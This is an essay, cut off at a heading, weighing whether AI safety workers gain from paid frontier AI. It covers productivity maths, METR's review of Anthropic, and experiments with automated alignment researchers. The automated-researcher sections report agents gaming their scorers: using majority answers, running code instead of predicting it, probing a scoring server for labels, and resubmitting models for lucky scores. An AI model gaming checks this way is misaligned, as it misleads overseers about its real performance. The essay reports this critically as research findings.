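*overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).*

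Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose that programming takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it three times as fast. Her work as a whole then goes 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/3), or about 1.36, times as fast. Even if AI wrote all her code instantly, she would work no more than 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast, because she would still have to choose questions, interpret results and write papers.

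| Share of time AI speeds up (*p*) | 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

For most safety workers, the share of work that AI speeds up matters more than the size of the speed-up. An experimental researcher may be near the third row, and a theorist or policy analyst who mostly reads and argues may be near the first. A share close to 1 would require agents that carry out whole research projects by themselves. If AI instead slowed programming as much as it did in METR's first trial, *s* would be 1/1.19, and the researcher with *p* = 0.4 would get about 7 percent less done.

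Workers often estimate *p* wrongly because they look at how they spend their time now. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, points out that the calculation depends on whether the share of time is measured before or after adopting AI. In an example from METR's transcript study, someone spends four hours a day with Claude Code, working four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same day would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the gain is 2.5 times. But if she also spent four hours a day on code before AI, *p* is 0.5 and the gain is only 1.6 times. When starting from today's hours, the correct *p* for the formula above is 16/20, or 0.8.

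The speed-up *s* should also account for the time spent checking the AI's output, which people easily leave out. Two large studies suggest that checking offsets much of the gain. Researchers from MIT and the Wharton School examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 percent, but software releases by only 20 percent. At Harvard, Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied over 700 companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, firms wrote 30 percent more code after adopting agents but did not close significantly more tasks, and submitted changes took 49 percent longer to reach the shared code.

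Scientists face the same problem, and mistakes may matter more in their work because their code produces the evidence. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), which concerns the physical sciences, argues that verifying code is replacing writing it as the main limit on researchers' time. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median score on technical questions about the resulting code fell from 100 to 87.5 percent. Safety researchers who write evaluation code with AI may likewise work faster but understand the code less well, which could lead them to publish wrong results.

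The formula can also underestimate the gain, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. METR calculates the speed gain on old tasks in the same way. In its example, *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 2, so the formula gives 1.33 times, the lowest of the three figures. A researcher who uses AI to run experiments that would otherwise have taken too long to program may gain more than the table shows, provided the experiments are worth running.

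### What code output at Anthropic implies

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR made an estimate that allows for researchers taking on work that uses more code. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa modelled research output as the amount of code raised to the power *p*, times everything else raised to the power 1 − *p*. He set *p* at 0.5, roughly the middle of the guesses he had collected from others. If AI helped only with code, an eightfold increase in code would make a researcher's total output 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as large. The bottleneck formula with *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 8 gives only 1.78 times, because it assumes researchers write no more code than their old projects needed.

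Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 times when he varies how easily code can substitute for other research work over the range he finds most plausible. It falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. His central guess was 2.5 times.

Kwa's inputs are less certain than his model. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, its real output rose only 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher falls to about 2. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, and people may write more because writing code has become fun. Kwa accepted all of this but thought only very large effects would bring the gain well below 2.

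Others at METR disagreed, and Kwa published his estimate alongside an objection from his colleague Nate Rush. Rush found a doubling plausible for an individual researcher but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single measure. If AI code were 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it had very little value, the increase in useful code would be closer to 2.5 times than 8. In Kwa's basic model, that gives a gain of about 1.6 times. Kwa and Rush differ over how much of the new code is worth having, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

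Even a correct estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers would overstate how much it speeds up research, which also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which making labour 2.83 times as productive, with computing power unchanged, makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast. A safety researcher with a fixed budget for running experiments faces the same limit, which a chat subscription does not raise.

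METR later saw much more of Anthropic's evidence, during an 11-week review that ended in October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used its strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. METR treated the employees' answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. The employees had put little effort into answering, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

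METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, concluding that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to the November findings by writing that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

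The review is good evidence that AI can speed up some kinds of AI research substantially, but weaker evidence that a safety worker would benefit from a subscription. Much of the acceleration appeared in models that Anthropic had not released, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also cautions that the benchmarks cover tasks with answers that are easy to check. Much safety research is about whether a model is hiding something, or whether a method will still work on stronger systems, and progress on either question is hard to score.

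### The comparisons nobody has made

The closest thing to direct evidence on safety workers comes from METR's own employees. It consists of seven employees' transcripts from one month and self-reports from a survey in which METR employees were one subgroup. None of the randomized trials described here was conducted on safety researchers.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes a randomized trial that gives some of 1,260 quantitative social scientists access to Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. The trial was still running in May 2026, and Anthropic said it would publish the results later. In a survey before the trial, the 20 percent who already used coding agents had posted about 75 percent more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had started only about 10 percent more projects, and there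 was no sign that they submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic warns that these early adopters may have been more productive before they used the agents, so the agents may not have caused any of the difference in working papers.

More fundamentally, these studies compare AI with no AI, so they do not measure how much more a frontier model helps than a cheaper or open-weight one. Suppose a free model made the researcher's programming twice as fast and a paid one made it three times as fast. With *p* = 0.4, her overall speedup would be 1.25 times with the free model and 1.36 times with the paid one. Switching to the paid model would therefore add about 9 percent to what she gets done, a quarter of the 36 percent gain over using no AI.

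Respondents to METR's survey put their value gain from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later, so by their own account a year of progress made AI about 1.54 times as useful. If usefulness grew steadily, a worker would get roughly 15 to 24 percent more done with the newest models than with open-weight models, which Epoch AI found to lag by four to six months. Those numbers are probably too high, because respondents had also become better at using the tools over the year and may have overstated their gains in both years. But the gap could be larger for someone whose work depends on a skill that only the newest models have.

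*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, argues that good data on people working with AI is missing and proposes four kinds of experiment to collect it. A trial comparing frontier models with older ones should be easier to run than the trials METR has tried. METR struggled to find developers who would give up AI for half their tasks. Safety researchers might object much less to using last year's model for half of theirs, and the organisers could hide which model was answering. A single researcher could run a crude version by flipping a coin before each task to choose between the paid and the free model, then recording how long the task took and whether the result was useful.

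## Handing alignment research to AI agents

An agent that could choose research questions, run the experiments and interpret the results would remove the bottleneck that non-programming work creates, and a researcher could run many copies of it at once. This possibility gives safety workers a much stronger argument for paying the labs than faster programming does. The labs use agents to develop more capable models. Safety research will fall further behind if safety researchers don't use equally good agents, and a few hundred dollars a month is little to pay to keep up.

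Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They write that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, used nine agents.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they use a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger model in place of the system being supervised. Wen and colleagues used two small open-weight Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The teacher predicted which of two chat replies people preferred. The researchers then trained the student on these imperfect predictions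 and measured how well it predicted preferences on new pairs.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

*PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score).*

Suppose the teacher judges 60 percent of pairs correctly and the student would reach 80 percent if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 70 percent by learning from the teacher, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

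Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, the code for the human-tuned methods, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that scored its attempts. Each also received a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the project cost about $18,000 in tokens (the units of text labs charge for) and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

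The comparison is biased in the agents' favor. The two researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Even at ten hours a day each, the researchers would have worked 140 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

Some of the agents cheated. On a set of mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On a coding task, where the student had to predict whether programs worked, an agent ran them instead. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries but had not predicted the tricks. Limiting submissions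 helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours.

The agents' best method did fairly well on tasks they had not worked on, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method the researchers tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

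The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported this as the results vanishing in production, but Anthropic's test was narrower than that suggests. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but according to the full write-up it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, not the one that reached 0.97. The researchers also suspect they did a poor job of drawing out what Sonnet 4 already knew. The agents' best method might therefore still work on a large model, but nobody has shown that it does.

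### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems, choosing ten failures that included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, propose a training method, and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

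The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the agents' top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

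For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people submitted one idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and six human proposals closed 20 percent on average, but Anthropic says Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

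The claim that the agents largely preserved the models' general abilities is also weaker than it sounds. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers' check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

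The blog version has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but all ten failures already had public benchmarks. Someone had to notice each failure, decide that it mattered and build a test for it. Agents that optimise against such tests can save safety researchers a lot of work, but those earlier steps are still necessary.

### Questions without a score

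*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, which no benchmark could settle. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed from what a model expects. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credits for each paper, and rented computing power for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

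The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found their first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them within hours, and wrote papers about why nothing had worked. Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the same faults, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

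The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, though they disclosed this and released the reviews. They also collected predictions beforehand, and nearly all the colleagues they asked expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, which did not happen. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can do the engineering, but weaker evidence about how far they are from doing the rest of the research.

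Feedback probably explains the difference from Anthropic's results. Anthropic's agents learned after every attempt whether the score had gone up, while these agents had to judge for themselves whether an experiment had answered the question. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that people are still pivotal when agents create new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. But Chen and colleagues found that when the benchmarks already existed, agents did no better if they started from a human idea.

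### The case for automating early

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues against waiting for better agents before automating safety work. In what the post calls pipeline automation, AI carries out a process that people have designed, such as writing thousands of test questions or searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas. The author thought that many safety pipelines were ready to automate, but was much more sceptical that the models of the time could automate research.

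The author argues for starting early because the period in which AI could do much of the work may last only months or a few years. Researchers who have already built pipelines, metrics and detailed project proposals could start using each new model on the day it appears to make the next one safer. The author expects later systems to make most of this preparation obsolete, so its value is a head start of perhaps a few months.

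*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much work could be lost to a slow start. If safety researchers had one year in which AI made them three times as productive and another in which it made them ten times as productive, they would do 13 years of work in two, a gain of 11 years. If delays and other difficulties halved that gain, it would be about six years. The post also suggests putting off some engineering-heavy projects until agents can carry them out, which is a reason to spend less on agents now.

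Some critics worry that researchers will automate the wrong things. A commenter on the Apollo researcher's post feared that people would be catastrophically misled into outsourcing parts of the problem that are hard to check. Another warned that automating experiments without the theory behind them could set off rapid AI self-improvement before anyone has a framework that would hold for superintelligence.

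*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at AISI, develops this worry in detail. It assumes that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging anything. Someone still has to combine all the research into a judgment about whether the next model is safe to deploy. That task is "fuzzy", meaning that it has no clear standard for a correct answer, and people may get it systematically wrong. In most fields later results expose such mistakes, but in alignment a lab might discover its mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

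Errors in alignment research could be harder to find when AI agents do the work. Training on human approval can leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers do not look for them. And because copies of a model share the same weights and training, ten studies by those copies may repeat one error while appearing to confirm each other. A safety field that relied on one lab's agents would be especially vulnerable to this last problem, and buying a stronger model from the same lab would not solve it.

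*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful. It proposes starting with research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs, then using the results to help automate the rest safely. Anthropic's experiments fit the first part of that plan. The optimists and the AISI researchers mainly disagree about whether the second part would work.

### Model, software or computing power

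People who accept the case for early automation disagree about what groups outside the labs lack. In the discussion of the Apollo researcher's post, one commenter thought that progress required frontier models and a lot of computing power, so individuals might do better to join a lab's safety team first. Another replied that outside groups get frontier models early enough. He thought the bottleneck was the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, stores its notes and decides what it does next. He said it could take more than two years to build, and that a good one might make current models as useful as the next generation.

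Tests of coding agents give him some support. *GVS5H* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, with a scaffold that plans and delegates the work, was as accurate as a single call to GPT-5.6 Terra at under half the price. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), Claude Code used 2.8 times as many tokens on average as OpenCode, another scaffold, with the same models. Across nine combinations of model and scaffold, higher token costs were not associated with higher scores. However, these tests had clear measures of success, and they do not show that software can supply the judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.

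To check whether their scaffold had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. The model still matters to some extent, since they had earlier dropped GPT-5.3 Codex because it could not use their original scaffold effectively. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. An outside researcher who pays for the best model on sale may therefore not get the lab's best model for AI research.

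For problems with a clear score, a weaker agent may be enough. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training data to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model by Epoch AI's index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, which the released Opus 4.8 went through, closed 72 percent. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the comparison covers only those ten failures. But Anthropic includes the Sonnet family in its free plan, so the result does not suggest that this kind of work needs the most expensive model.

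None of the three experiments used an open-weight model as the researcher. The agents in the April experiment ran on Opus 4.6, which CAISI judged similar in cyber capabilities to the open-weight GLM-5.2. An open-weight agent could therefore plausibly do comparable work now, though this is far from certain. Anthropic has released the code for both of its experiments, so an outside group could test this by giving the same failure to Claude and to an open-weight agent. The difference in score would be close to a direct measurement of the extra gain from using Claude.

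Computing power would limit the group in either case. Anthropic's agents succeeded by trying many ideas quickly, which took little computing power because the models they trained were small. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each test would take a long time even with a better subscription.

### What agent-run research costs

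A chat subscription has a fixed price, but agents can run day and night, and most of the work in these experiments went through the API or a service with similar billing.

| Work | Size of the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 800 agent-hours on one problem | About $18,000, including model training |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 240 agent-hours on one failure | Up to about $960 for the agents' API use, with computing power extra |
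| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days on one paper | API budget of $3,000, plus computing power |

Chen and colleagues estimate a cost of $4 per agent-hour, so running five agents for 48 hours comes to $960. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so one person's eight-hour attempt could cost $1,200. Agents are much cheaper than people for work of this kind, but they are still expensive next to a subscription. The $3,000 budget for one paper would pay for 15 months of a $200 plan, and the April experiment cost as much as seven and a half years of it. The $100 of API credits in Anthropic's Max plan would run the five agents for about five hours.

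Bills are also hard to predict. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the Claude agents spent less than half of their budgets, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up a budget of the same size in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which used agents to reanalyse published finance papers, reports a median of 126 million tokens per paper in ten sampled runs. The agents wrote only 1.29 million of these. Most of the rest was probably text they reread repeatedly, which labs usually charge for at a lower rate.

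Better software can cut these bills substantially. On one task in *AIM* (2026), which tests ways of managing an agent's research ideas, the average run used between 19 million and 370 million input tokens, depending on the method. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), an open-weight model completed the same software task with 17,416 tokens in one scaffold and 2.4 million in another. A researcher who pays by the token and chooses an inefficient scaffold could pay a lab many times more for the same result.

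A safety worker who moves from chatting with a model to running agents is making a new and much larger purchase, which the reasons for the original subscription may not justify. Part of the money goes to the provider of computing power for experiments, and the rest goes to the AI lab unless the agent uses an open-weight model.

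## What using a model teaches about its capabilities

Safety workers who use frontier AI only to learn what it can do justify that use by firsthand familiarity, meaning knowledge of what models can do that comes from using them. They usually add that anyone who judges AI by a free or outdated model will badly misjudge it. Learning this way requires far less spending than running agents around the clock, which can cost thousands of dollars. 80,000 Hours thought one paid month and about ten hours of practice would be a reasonable start.

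How much firsthand familiarity matters depends on the job. An alignment researcher has to decide what to delegate to a model and which behaviours are worth testing. If she last tried an agent a year ago, she may spend a week on something an agent could now do in an afternoon. She may also design an experiment around a weakness that newer models no longer have, though her experiments will probably correct her outdated view of what models can do.

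A forecaster needs to know how good AI is now and how fast it is improving. Using the current model helps him judge how good it is, but he has to compare models from different dates to see how fast they are improving. An advocate has to make true statements to legislators and journalists. She can rely on a few well-checked examples, so she needs less knowledge than a researcher, but she may repeat an outdated example for years if nobody in her audience knows better.

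### Free and paid users

In December 2023, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, described asking audiences which versions of ChatGPT they had used (quoted in Willison, 2023). Almost everyone had used the free version, but almost nobody had used GPT-4, which was then the paid model. He increasingly thought that OpenAI, by making the "bad" AI free, had kept people from seeing why AI seemed so important to a minority.

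Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in April 2026 that free and old models did not reflect what the newest agents could do. He thought that many people had tried free ChatGPT the year before and let it shape their views too much. Some were laughing at viral videos in which OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud, got simple questions wrong, such as whether to drive or walk to a car wash. At the same time, OpenAI's best paid Codex model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base, or find and exploit vulnerabilities in computer systems.

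The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that people tend to assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. When he asked ChatGPT's voice mode for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, it answered April 2024. He concluded that it was a GPT-4o-era model, so people who tested ChatGPT by voice were testing a model about two years old, and most of them probably didn't know.

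Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company HyperWrite, went further, claiming in a widely shared essay that the free version was more than a year behind the paid one. He compared judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone. The Fast Company column *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026) called the one-year figure provably false and told readers they could learn a lot about the state of AI without paying. Karpathy's example does not refute the column, because it concerns a neglected feature and the people he had in mind had used ChatGPT a year earlier. Someone who uses the free version today is at least not judging AI by last year's model.

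Anthropic's free plan, which includes Sonnet but not Claude Code, shows how both sides can be partly right. Free users can talk to a fairly strong model but cannot give it a computer terminal and watch it work for an hour, which is the experience that impressed Karpathy. The free plan differs from paid plans more in what users can have the model do than in the model itself.

Most people have seen only the free side of this gap. New England Public Media (2026) reported a Bank of America Institute estimate, based on the bank's customer transactions, that about 3 percent of American households were paying for AI in February. That was about 10 percent more households than a year earlier. The estimate does not count the many people whose employer or university pays. An advocate who uses only free tools knows what most of her audience has seen, but may underrate the technology. If she spends her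 days in Claude Code, she may describe abilities that her listeners cannot find on their phones.

### Paying for the right model and giving it the wrong tasks

Karpathy's post also gives a reason to doubt that an ordinary subscription teaches much. He wrote that even for people who pay $200 a month, many of the new capabilities are "peaky", meaning concentrated in highly technical work. The models had improved much less noticeably at search, writing and advice.

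Karpathy gave two reasons why AI has improved most in technical work. Labs improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers and works best when a computer can check those answers. A program either passes its tests or fails them, while essays can't be scored as clearly. Technical work is also worth more to business customers, so the labs put most of their effort there. He said the people most shaken by recent progress both pay for the newest agents and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. The post he was answering claimed that people are awed by AI exactly in proportion to how much they use it to code.

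Suppose an advocate buys the 200-dollar plan and uses it to polish her newsletter. She has the right model, but AI has improved little at that task, so she might reasonably conclude that it has hardly changed in a year. She would probably learn more by watching a programmer use the model for an afternoon.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, worked out why uneven ability is hard to learn about. In his model, tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to guess in between. If a task *x* lies between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error of the guess is

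*σ² = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).*

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it reaches 0.5 in a gap 2 units long and 2 in a gap 8 units long. Users may know how reliable the AI is on average, but they cannot see where the known points are.

Gans compares this to crossing a bridge whose planks sag more when the pylons are further apart. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20 percent of her time on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she will accept no more than 6 metres, she is right to stay off the bridge, even though its average span is under her limit. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but she still spends 80 percent of her time on the longer ones. When the known points fall at random,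 as in the full model, the gap around a typical task is on average twice the average gap.

This partly supports the familiarity claim. Someone who uses a model for a varied set of her own tasks sees its failures as often as they occur in her work, while an average over the model's strengths and weaknesses can make it look more reliable than she will find it. But Gans also shows that people learn slowly where a model works when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. People who give the AI only tasks they think are safe, like the advocate with the newsletter, never discover what else it can do, a problem he calls the "abstention trap".

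Gans's paper is theoretical, so it doesn't estimate how many hours of use a safety worker needs. It does suggest that she will learn most from tasks where she is unsure whether the model will succeed and can check the result. A researcher can test whether the model's code runs and gives the right numbers. An advocate who does not program could ask an agent to analyse a public spreadsheet whose totals she already knows.

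What users learn about a model's capabilities also depends on their skill. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach) records Karpathy's view that "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI, raises what everyone can do, while people who are very good at directing agents gain far more than tenfold. If so, a beginner who spends ten hours with a model sees roughly the least it can do. Karpathy's figure is only an impression, though, and experts also have trouble keeping up. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Karpathy found agents promising but far from reliable. By March 2026, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026), he was in a "state of psychosis" trying to work out what was possible. An advocate who had learned the tools thoroughly in October 2025 would have needed to learn them again in the spring.

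### Abilities that chat does not show

One contributor to an AI safety forum described abilities that tend not to show up in ordinary chat, using examples from GPT-4's base model, the version before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant. When Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, used the model to help him write, it repeatedly attributed the text to him. A fairly well-known programmer gave it two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her drafts that included her name. The contributor expected such abilities to be hard to find in a chat model, because training makes chat models less likely to make bold guesses about the user.

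The contributor concluded that researchers need open-ended exploration as well as tests, and compared it to Jane Goodall's years of watching chimpanzees in the wild. A test can only reveal what its designer thought to look for. This is a good argument for researchers to spend time with models, but it applies less to forecasters and advocates, who rarely need to discover a capability before anyone else. It is also a weak argument for a chat subscription, which provides the kind of model in which these abilities are hidden. A researcher could instead download the base version of an open-weight model, if its developer has published one.

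Asking a model what it can do is an unreliable substitute for using it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for Claude models. On multi-step tasks, several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked.

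### Whether use improves judgement

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey in which most people who used no AI tools had a low opinion of what AI could do, while casual and proficient users overwhelmingly had a high one. But only 6.5 percent of the participants were non-users, and people who already like AI are more likely to use it. A higher opinion is also not necessarily more accurate. The paper cites earlier work which found that frequent users trust AI more and see less risk in it. A safety worker who uses AI to sharpen her judgement may also become less worried, whether or not that is justified.

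An experiment with students provides the clearest evidence that use improves judgement. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI predicted that it would raise their own test scores by 25.5 percentage points. The actual effect was 3.9 points, and students with AI predicted an effect of 3.0 points. Both groups predicted nearly the same raw scores, so they differed mainly in how much they credited to AI.

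The result gives the familiarity claim only limited support. Students without AI overestimated AI, whereas the claim is usually that non-users underestimate it. When students predicted AI's effect on other people, those with AI said 11.2 points and those without it said 14.2, both far too high. Using AI taught students a lot about its effect on themselves but little about its effect on others, which is what forecasters and advocates have to judge.

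In other settings, experience with AI did not correct people's mistaken beliefs about how they used it or what they gained from it. After weeks of work in METR's first trial, programmers still believed that AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people. Participants predicted that they would use AI on 33 percent of tasks but used it on 47 percent. On easy versions of the tasks, they predicted 20 percent and used it on 38 percent. They also overestimated how much AI helped with simple tasks. A worker may therefore be wrong about how she uses a model and what she gains from it, without noticing.

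People's conclusions from using a model also depend on what they heard about it beforehand. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A web page introduced the model, but for two thirds of participants it described a stronger or weaker one. All participants then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

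Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one than they had been given rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. People's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it, but the quality of the finished work did not predict the change. Expectations influenced frequent chatbot users as much as everyone else.

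The session was short, and the tasks were soft ones, the kind where Karpathy says recent models have improved least. Someone who watches an agent repair a program all day gets clearer feedback. But the quality of the finished work depended on the model's actual strength, not on how it was described. A safety worker would therefore learn more about a paid model from a blind comparison of outputs than from her impression after a month of using a model that everyone calls the best.

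In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) tested whether experienced users predict a model's behaviour better. They paid 300 people to make choices in economic problems and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In one problem, participants had 100 tokens and could give some to a stranger. On average, participants gave 27 and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49. The researchers scored predictions from 0, if the average prediction matched the average human choice, to 1, if it matched the model's choice. This one scored 0.20, the highest of the nine problems scored this way.

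People who had used AI more did not predict the model's choices more accurately, whether the researchers looked at heavy use, paid use or use of particular models. The average participant used AI two days a week, so few participants may have had as much experience as an alignment researcher. The experiment also tested predictions of a model's choices rather than its capabilities. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that regular users of a model come to understand how it will behave.

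He and colleagues also summarise a study by Vafa and others, who asked people to predict how well a person or a language model would do at one task from how well they had done at another. People predicted other people's performance well but language models' performance poorly. If a model writes an elegant speech, a user may infer that it can check a budget, as a person who wrote that well probably could. An advocate who generalises from a few chats is making this kind of inference.

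### The record of forecasters

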